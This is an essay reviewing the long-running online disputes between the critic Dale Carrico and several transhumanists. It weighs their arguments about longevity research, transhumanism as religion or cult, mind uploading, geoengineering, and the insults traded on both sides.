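Carrico had already discussed the best test of this on Amor Mundi, in *"Technological Immortalism" As Superlativity Discourse* (2007). Anne Corwin had argued on her blog that treating high blood pressure keeps people healthy for longer and counts as basic healthcare, so treatments for cell loss or mitochondrial mutations might one day do so too. Carrico agreed, but he thought advocates should call their research on ageing "healthcare" instead of calling blood-pressure treatment part of a war on ageing. He included research on the "Seven Deadly Things", the kinds of bodily damage that SENS, a research programme associated with the gerontologist Aubrey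 de Grey, aimed to repair.

Carrico conceded that medicine would almost certainly unsettle how people understand pregnancy, illness, ageing and death. He thought this would happen even if the aim were only to make everyone as healthy as today's healthiest people and let them live a hundred-odd years, as the luckiest do now.

The only comment under the post is apparently Corwin's. She agreed with much of the post. She wrote that longevity enthusiasts in the 1970s had written books and met for stimulating conversation without getting much done, and that she had begun to wonder whether grandiose talk was hurting the cause again. But she didn't see what was deranged about the idea that age-related death might someday be extremely rare. She asked whether it was "superlative" to imagine that, or whether the word applied only to people who promised it would happen soon and by one particular path.

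Carrico didn't answer her there, and I think her question breaks the dilemma.

 

A programme to make death from old age rare goes beyond what nearly everyone already supports. Someone cured of cancer at 85 will probably die of something else before long, so people with this aim have a reason to study the damage that underlies many diseases, while people who only want better treatment for each disease may not. The goal affects which experiments get done, and those experiments can fail. Fusion research is similar. Everyone wants electricity, but fusion researchers want something more ambitious. After decades of work they have no commercial power station, but they have designs and measurements and don't depend on faith.

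Carrico could say that research on ageing is healthcare and that he had never opposed it. But then he would be accepting the aim and objecting only to the name and the hopes people attach to it. The dilemma is stronger against wishes that come with no research plan, such as the private asteroid in Stiegler's story. Judging anything with a plan requires looking at the research. Carrico began to do this in 2009, when he wrote that de Grey, Drexler and Yudkowsky were not leaders in any existing scientific field. That objection is relevant, but it concerns the quality of their work and doesn't follow from the dilemma.

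Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon and a transhumanist, responded differently. In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, Cannon (2009) agreed that superlative talk was nonsensical and harmful but denied that transhumanism needed it. Some theologies have gods who are still progressing, he pointed out, so criticism of absolute perfection doesn't apply to them, and transhumanism can also do without absolutes. He denied that transhumanism without superlatives would just be Carrico's own politics, because transhumanists had a different aesthetic. He also argued that what Carrico called cult-like attributes were a source of strength, because a religious attitude outlasts "eloquent moderation".

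Cannon's example of the progressing gods is good because it separates religion from superlatives. But he didn't name anything that a moderate transhumanist wants and Carrico doesn't. The difference he offered was an aesthetic and a religious attitude, which is close to what Carrico had said was left over. They disagreed mainly about whether this was a good thing.

### Santa Claus

On 27 October 2007, Carrico told Prisco that he had no objection to faith as such. Prisco had complained in the comments of Amor Mundi that Carrico was intolerant of people who shared his politics but disagreed with him about unrelated things. Prisco wrote that he could believe in Santa Claus and the Easter Bunny and still agree with Carrico on political issues. Carrico replied that he had never said otherwise.

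His reply had opened by distinguishing five kinds of belief, which his post of the day before helps to explain:

- **Instrumental** beliefs are about how things work, and science provisionally brings people to agree on them.
- **Moral** beliefs belong to the way of life of a particular community.
- **Aesthetic** beliefs belong to a person's private idea of perfection.
- **Ethical** beliefs make a claim on everyone's agreement.
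- **Political** beliefs are about how people with incompatible wishes can share a world.

Carrico thought that being rational includes using the right kind of belief for each purpose, and that superlative futurology consisted of moral and aesthetic beliefs that their holders mistook for other kinds of belief. So he didn't mind if Prisco enjoyed Santa Claus in private. He would object if Prisco founded a Santa cult, wanted schools to teach "Santa Science" instead of Darwin, or published policy papers on elf toymaking as the answer to global poverty. The joke about policy papers applies most naturally to think tanks like the IEET, where Prisco sat on the board and Carrico was apparently a fellow.

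This is a sensible rule about tolerance, but it is harder to apply than the example suggests. Unlike the existence of Santa Claus, the possibility of general AI was an open question in 2007, and Carrico himself treated it as one. An unusual belief about technology, even a mistaken one, can be an ordinary instrumental belief rather than faith, depending on whether the person who holds it responds to evidence.

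In 2016 Prisco agreed with Jones that mind uploading was very unlikely to arrive in time for anyone now alive, and found Jones's predictions more plausible than Kurzweil's. He also wrote that transhumanists like him "don't make predictions, but plans", and that when they said something "will" happen they were stating an intention. That answers the charge of fatalism, but a plan is still only worth following if there is some reason to think it can work.

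Prisco told Carrico in the same exchange that he had never given religion much importance, so he felt free to consider interesting ideas whatever religious analogies they suggested. Carrico thought it naive to believe anyone could have such command of his own motives. Prisco had been thinking about religion that year. First Things' *Give Me That New Transhumanist Religion* quotes him in January 2007 as "very interested" in attempts to create transhumanist religions based on science but offering hope of another life, even to people already dead.

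### From "unreligion" to religion

By October 2008 Prisco accepted that transhumanism resembled a religion, but he called it an "unreligion" because he thought it had many of the benefits of religion and none of the drawbacks. He was a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which also called itself an unreligion. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline*, the order held its first meeting in June 2008 in a city in the online game World of Warcraft. Prisco later founded the Turing Church. By 2016 he was coping with death by hoping that future science would resurrect the dead, an approach he described as "openly religious".

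This confirms part of what Carrico said about Prisco, but Prisco wasn't typical. An article on Metanexus reports that most transhumanists were atheists and that many thought a believer in God couldn't be a transhumanist.

Scholars have also argued over the comparison. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász argue for calling transhumanism a religion, which they define, following William James, as a set of experiences that shape a person's identity. That definition is broad enough to include many things that aren't usually called religions. A writer in The New Atlantis, which is critical of transhumanism, took the opposite view, arguing that biblical religion is rooted in a binding discipline that transhumanism doesn't offer.

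### Was it a cult?

A movement can resemble a religion without being a cult. When people call a group a cult, they usually mean that its leaders can't be questioned, that it controls its members' money, work or friendships, and that it punishes those who disagree or leave. These features don't depend on religion, since Quakers have none of them and a secular political sect can have all of them.

Most of Carrico's evidence was about belief. He showed that Stiegler's 1989 story and books from the next dozen years presented much the same picture of the future, with robots, nanotechnology and immortality. He listed members' names for outsiders, such as "Luddites" and "Deathists". He also pointed to "would-be gurus". Anissimov's habit of presenting a few figures from the movement's own organisations as leaders of their fields gives that some support. But admiring a leader doesn't mean obeying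 one, and many political movements have a fixed picture of the future and rude names for their opponents.

A commenter on the 24 October post added a long quotation from L. Ron Hubbard's son, who said that professors, doctors and scientists had readily fallen for Scientology. The quotation was a good answer to Anissimov's remark that many educated people found superlative arguments persuasive, since educated people can be taken in, but it isn't evidence that transhumanists had been.

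Carrico gave no evidence in these posts that leaders controlled members' lives or punished anyone for disagreeing or leaving, and some evidence suggests they did not. The Metanexus article describes "vigorous discussions" within the World Transhumanist Association about its basic values. jfehlinger, who had once admired Yudkowsky, could mock him in public. The IEET, with Prisco on its board, published both Carrico's attacks and Prisco's reply.

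## How did the two sides treat each other, and how did the exchanges end?

Many of the October 2007 exchanges began in the comments on Carrico's own blog. When a comment interested or annoyed him, he moved it into a new post, under a note such as "Upgraded and adapted from Comments", and answered it phrase by phrase. He was still doing this in February 2013, when he posted *Advice to a Sad Robot Cultist*.

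This made his opponents prominent on the blog but took away their control over how their text appeared. In a post on Amor Mundi on 29 October, Carrico cut Anissimov's comment about the Singularity Institute into nine pieces. When Anissimov began a sentence about humanity's first experience of "stepping beyond", Carrico interrupted with "Cue the music." When Anissimov said there was nothing wrong with "these conventional human patterns", Carrico thanked "our future Robot Overlords". The part of the comment that identified those patterns is missing from the post.

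Those two replies and a third, about science fiction films, contain only jokes, and the phrases they answer contain no argument either. In the other six, Carrico asks for a definition, disputes a claim or recommends a policy, usually with some mockery. He also told the singularitarians to read fifteen theorists, among them Adorno, Arendt, Foucault and Haraway, and said their work had too much "Amway and Heinlein" in it to count as science.

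Carrico still introduced Anissimov as "Friend of Blog" and Prisco as a long-time one, and he thanked everyone for commenting. The label may have been partly a joke, but he kept talking to them.

On 27 October Carrico apologised for a "testy" reply to Prisco, explaining that people had told him his theory was too abstruse and that he wrote more clearly in that temper. They had a point. The reply's Santa Claus analogy makes the difference between private faith and public policy easy to follow, unlike the terms "omni-predicated" and "super-predicated" in the previous day's scheme. But Carrico also thought the ridicule sometimes got in the way. A day later he warned readers of his answer to Roko that they would have to "wade through some snark" to reach the argument, and suggested they read his summary instead.

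### What the transhumanists said about him

The transhumanists were usually more polite, but they too tended to explain why Carrico disagreed instead of answering his arguments. Roko's post "Imagination Is Banned" accused him of "outdated heuristics". Roko wrote that most people throw out silly-sounding ideas without thinking about them, but a mathematician and scientist has been trained not to. Carrico pointed out that this was condescending to someone who had been writing about these ideas for years.

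Others doubted his grasp of science. Carrico said the two most common complaints about him, that he had too little imagination and too little scientific knowledge, were "literally opposite claims", but a person can lack both.

Prisco accused Carrico of fear as well as intolerance, suggesting that critics like him were scared of falling back into religious habits they had found hard to shed. Carrico replied that he had been a cheerful atheist for twenty-four years, and that giving up pepperoni had been far harder than giving up God. This answers the charge if Carrico is a reliable witness to his own feelings, but in the same post he told Prisco that nobody has that kind of mastery over his motives. Carrico had made the same kind of accusation against transhumanists when he traced their forecasts to a fear of finitude.

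By 2016 Prisco was openly trading insults with Carrico. In his review of Jones's book, he called Carrico "an asshole, but one with a sense of humor", who said intelligent things when he forgot to be one. He also attributed Carrico's views entirely to hatred of libertarianism. This was another guess about motives, and a poor one, since Carrico also quarreled with Hughes, a fellow social democrat. Yet Prisco described himself as an avid reader of Carrico's blog and recalled laughing for ten minutes at a series of insults against himself.

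### Anissimov's other quarrel

Anissimov also fell out with critics whose style was different from Carrico's. He had attacked Futurisms, a New Atlantis blog whose writers oppose transhumanism on humanist grounds. According to a reply by one of its bloggers, Anissimov had claimed that his critics objected for religious reasons and wanted the same immortality he did, but expected to get it "through magic". The blogger called this lazy and dishonest, and described Anissimov's comments under his own post as "practically illiterate". The reply has no jokes about robots, but it is at least as harsh as anything Carrico wrote to Anissimov on 29 October.

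Anissimov answered mildly. He admitted that he had written "just a general complaining about religion", offered to read more of their papers, and asked whether they wanted to ban human enhancement or regulate it carefully, which he favoured himself. He could evidently be as careless about other people's motives as Carrico was, but he backed down more readily. (He did still assume the bloggers were religious.)

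Yudkowsky joined in and was less conciliatory. He challenged the other side to name one of its papers that engaged with "advanced" transhumanist writing, and listed himself among the advanced writers. The blogger named several pieces by a colleague, Charles Rubin. Another commenter quoted the list back with Yudkowsky's name under it.

The blogger also made a point that applies to Carrico, which is that calling an argument religious doesn't refute it.

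### "Robot Cultists"

In a post at The New Atlantis, one writer advised Carrico to drop the phrase "Robot Cultists". The writer thought that transhumanists cared more about biological enhancement than about robots, that the comparison with a cult was mostly wrong, and that repeating it made Carrico sound "as insular as his targets". But the writer also quoted one of Carrico's rants at length and called it "pretty much spot-on". In it, Carrico said that almost everyone would like to live in paradise, but few people are foolish enough to think it will appear if they clap louder. The writer objected mainly that many people would turn paradise down.

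A commenter defended the "robot" half of the name, writing that transhumanists had been relying since the late 1980s on smarter-than-human AI to deliver everything else they wanted, including the revival of frozen bodies. A supporter of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) replied that he thought AI was a delusion and that the commenter didn't speak for him.

Both sides were right about some transhumanists. AI was central for Anissimov and Yudkowsky, but Anne Corwin was mainly interested in longer, healthier lives. The "robot" part of Carrico's label "Robot Cult" therefore suited the opponent he answered most often but misdescribed some of the others. There was little evidence for the "cult" part.

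### Did he offer anything besides insults?

Prisco wrote that a chapter of Jones's book amounted to "Carrico minus insults", but also that Carrico, unlike Jones, "sticks to personal insults". These can't both be true. If removing the insults leaves a chapter's worth of argument, then Carrico had been making arguments, and Prisco replied to several of them in the same review.

Carrico's posts don't support the second claim either. In November 2007 the IEET published Prisco's "In Defense of Superlativity", which argued that nothing is supernatural, that our bodies and minds are therefore machines, and that a person is the information in his brain, which engineers could someday move to a longer-lasting computer. Carrico's reply on his blog was rude, and at one point used the word "idiocy". It also made three objections:

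- It doesn't follow that whatever isn't supernatural is a machine. A machine is something that somebody devised, and calling the body one takes for granted that somebody could devise a better one.
- "Information" might mean a man's memories, his dispositions, or whatever would let a copy pass for him. It always exists in some physical form, so it isn't clear what moving a self out of its body would mean.
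- Even if there is no soul to escape from a frozen brain, future doctors may not be able to revive it.

The first objection is mostly about the word "machine", which Prisco could have replaced with "physical system" without changing his argument. The second is much better, and Prisco partly answers it in his review of Jones. He wrote that if a mind can run only on material with certain properties, engineers will have to make such material. That might produce a working mind, but it doesn't show that the mind would be Prisco rather than a copy of him. Carrico made this point again in 2015, when he wrote that a scan of a self isn't that self.

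Prisco was right about one difference between Jones and Carrico. Jones argued from physics that Drexler's tiny machines would have to work against conditions that living cells exploit. Carrico rarely made arguments of this kind, and told Anissimov that the singularitarians weren't "ready for prime time critique in that vein". He could also write without ridicule. In a journal essay, Carrico (2013) called his ambition modest and said his distinctions weren't particularly original.

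Carrico sometimes used ridicule in place of an argument. He answered Anissimov's most concrete piece of evidence, the European conquests, with his row of "ifs", and never said what was wrong with the comparison. When Roko asked for contingency plans, Carrico replied only that "you guys really are awesome, if you do say so yourselves". The goofog parody, earlier in the same post, at least makes a point about probabilities.

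In January 2016 Carrico explained on Amor Mundi how he taught students to write arguments. He said a strong thesis is one that an intelligent person could oppose, and that answering objections to it often persuades readers more than further evidence does. His reply to Prisco's article meets his own standard in places, but his reply to Roko's modest request doesn't, because he never treated the request as something an intelligent person might say.

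### Dvorsky and geoengineering

Carrico's only known direct dispute with George Dvorsky came late, in 2012. That June, Dvorsky became a contributing editor at io9, and the IEET congratulated him, describing io9 as a "popular science website". In *Science?*, Carrico objected that io9 was mainly about science fiction, though he liked the site, and that transhumanists were once again confusing fiction with science.

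Carrico was angrier about Dvorsky's first article in the job, which advocated geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). A commenter on Carrico's blog described the proposal as 100 million tons of ultrathin spheres floating in the stratosphere, and thought it would have made a good short story. Carrico called geoengineering perhaps the most "world-destroying" kind of futurist talk at the time.

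A reader had posted a link to one of Carrico's critiques under Dvorsky's article, but io9 didn't feature the comment, so people saw it only if they clicked to show all comments. Carrico said he didn't know whether Dvorsky had anything to do with this, but that he wouldn't be surprised. He had no evidence that Dvorsky was involved. There is no sign that Dvorsky replied, or that the two had argued directly before.

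The 2012 post links to Carrico's case against geoengineering without restating it. He had made much of that case in *The Deep Anti-Ecology of the Futurological "Geo-Engineers"* (2011), a reply to an IEET article by R. Dennis Hansen, a planner at a federal agency in Utah. Hansen defined geoengineering as large-scale technological intervention in the climate. Carrico asked why reforestation, high-speed rail and white roofs didn't count, since they are also technological and could be done on a large scale. He suspected that futurists only noticed technology when it was spectacular.

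Carrico then argued that geoengineering would face the same political obstacles that had held up ordinary environmental policy. People become interested in it because governments have failed to cut emissions, he said, but somebody would still have to decide to fertilise the oceans or launch trillions of reflective disks, and pay for it. He thought such schemes would mainly benefit corporate and military elites, and would distract the people who took climate change seriously.

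The question about definitions is a good one for Hansen's "artificial trees", which would do the same job as real ones. It works less well for the reflective disks, which would cool the planet without removing any carbon dioxide. The political argument is also strong, but it overlooks that a few governments could launch disks without persuading billions of people to change how they live. That might make the scheme easier to carry out, but it would also give Carrico more reason to worry about who was deciding. He offered no evidence that geoengineering was distracting environmentalists.

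This was a real disagreement about policy, and Dvorsky could have answered it. But in June 2012 Carrico wrote out the insults and the complaint about the comments and only linked to the arguments, so readers who didn't follow the links would have seen little to answer.

### Ramez Naam

In April 2015 Carrico told someone on Twitter that Ramez Naam, like Kurzweil, was a transhumanist, "which means robot cultists". Naam replied that he didn't call himself a transhumanist, because he found the word divisive and misleading, and that he hardly ever talked about robots. Carrico reminded Naam that he had written the book *More Than Human*, and asked whether he regretted accepting a prize from the World Transhumanist Association in 2005 for contributions to transhumanism.

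Naam said he avoided the word because it made technologies sound weird that would seem normal if they ever arrived. He gave the example of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), since people had once talked of "test tube babies". Carrico answered that transhumanists had nothing to do with inventing or spreading IVF, and the next day he added that the success of one treatment doesn't mean every imagined treatment will work. Both statements are true, but Naam hadn't claimed otherwise and had brought up IVF to explain his choice of words.

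Carrico's argument about the label was stronger. He thought Naam was avoiding the word for the sake of public relations, and Naam came close to admitting this when he explained that the word created a false separation from the public.

Naam then posted images of old passages by Carrico, one of them apparently praising his book. Carrico protested that in the passage about the word he had been criticising the whole idea of transhumanism. But he accepted the main point of the reply and said he was "still paying for being too nice early on" to transhumanists, whom he had thought he could educate. In his blog post about the argument, he recalled being friendly with some of the more scholarly socialists among them and often softening his criticism in the hope of changing their minds.

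Naam left to finish writing a talk. Carrico wished him luck and said he was still interested in discussing substantive criticisms of transhumanism.

### How the exchanges ended

The same day, Carrico told another Twitter user that he had spent years exposing transhumanists and singularitarians, and that his more recent work was about the methods of mainstream think tanks. Nine months later, Prisco remarked in his review that Carrico hadn't been insulting him much lately and guessed that they were both getting old, though Carrico's shift to writing about think tanks may be a better explanation.

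In late January 2016, Amor Mundi was mostly about the contest between Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders for the Democratic nomination, but Carrico still wrote about transhumanism. He recommended a post in which Jones found transhumanist rhetoric in the talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" at Davos, and he called the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky a "robocultic techno-immortalist" two days after Minsky died. He was also planning a book, provisionally titled *The Future Is A Fraud*. It would trace the membership and financial ties between transhumanist groups, which his earlier essay had only hinted at, and he promised that it would have plenty of "polemical zingers".

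There is no sign of a formal break or a reconciliation between Carrico and Anissimov, Prisco or Dvorsky. Carrico gave the title "Unperson" to his account of the period when the IEET republished his work. That sounds like a grievance, but the title alone doesn't show what happened. Prisco resigned from the institute's board in 2021, according to the Wikipedia entry *Giulio Prisco*. The entry also describes him as "repeatedly at odds" with Carrico, a statement an editor has marked as needing a citation.

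In a 2022 article for Gizmodo, Dvorsky looked back on the transhumanist movement. He still chaired the IEET's board, but he said he barely wrote about transhumanism any more and had turned to spaceflight. He remembered critics ranging from the religious right to the "anti-technological left". The latter label doesn't fit Carrico, who was on the left but wanted more public money for research.

Some of what Dvorsky's colleagues told him would have pleased Carrico. PJ Manney, a novelist on the institute's board, blamed the movement's troubles on its neglect of consequences and its "narcissistic demands". Hughes thought the time for a single transhumanist movement had passed, and that several more specific movements would grow out of it. The IEET's was technoprogressivism, a word Carrico had stopped using years earlier because he didn't want to seem to endorse transhumanists' use of it.
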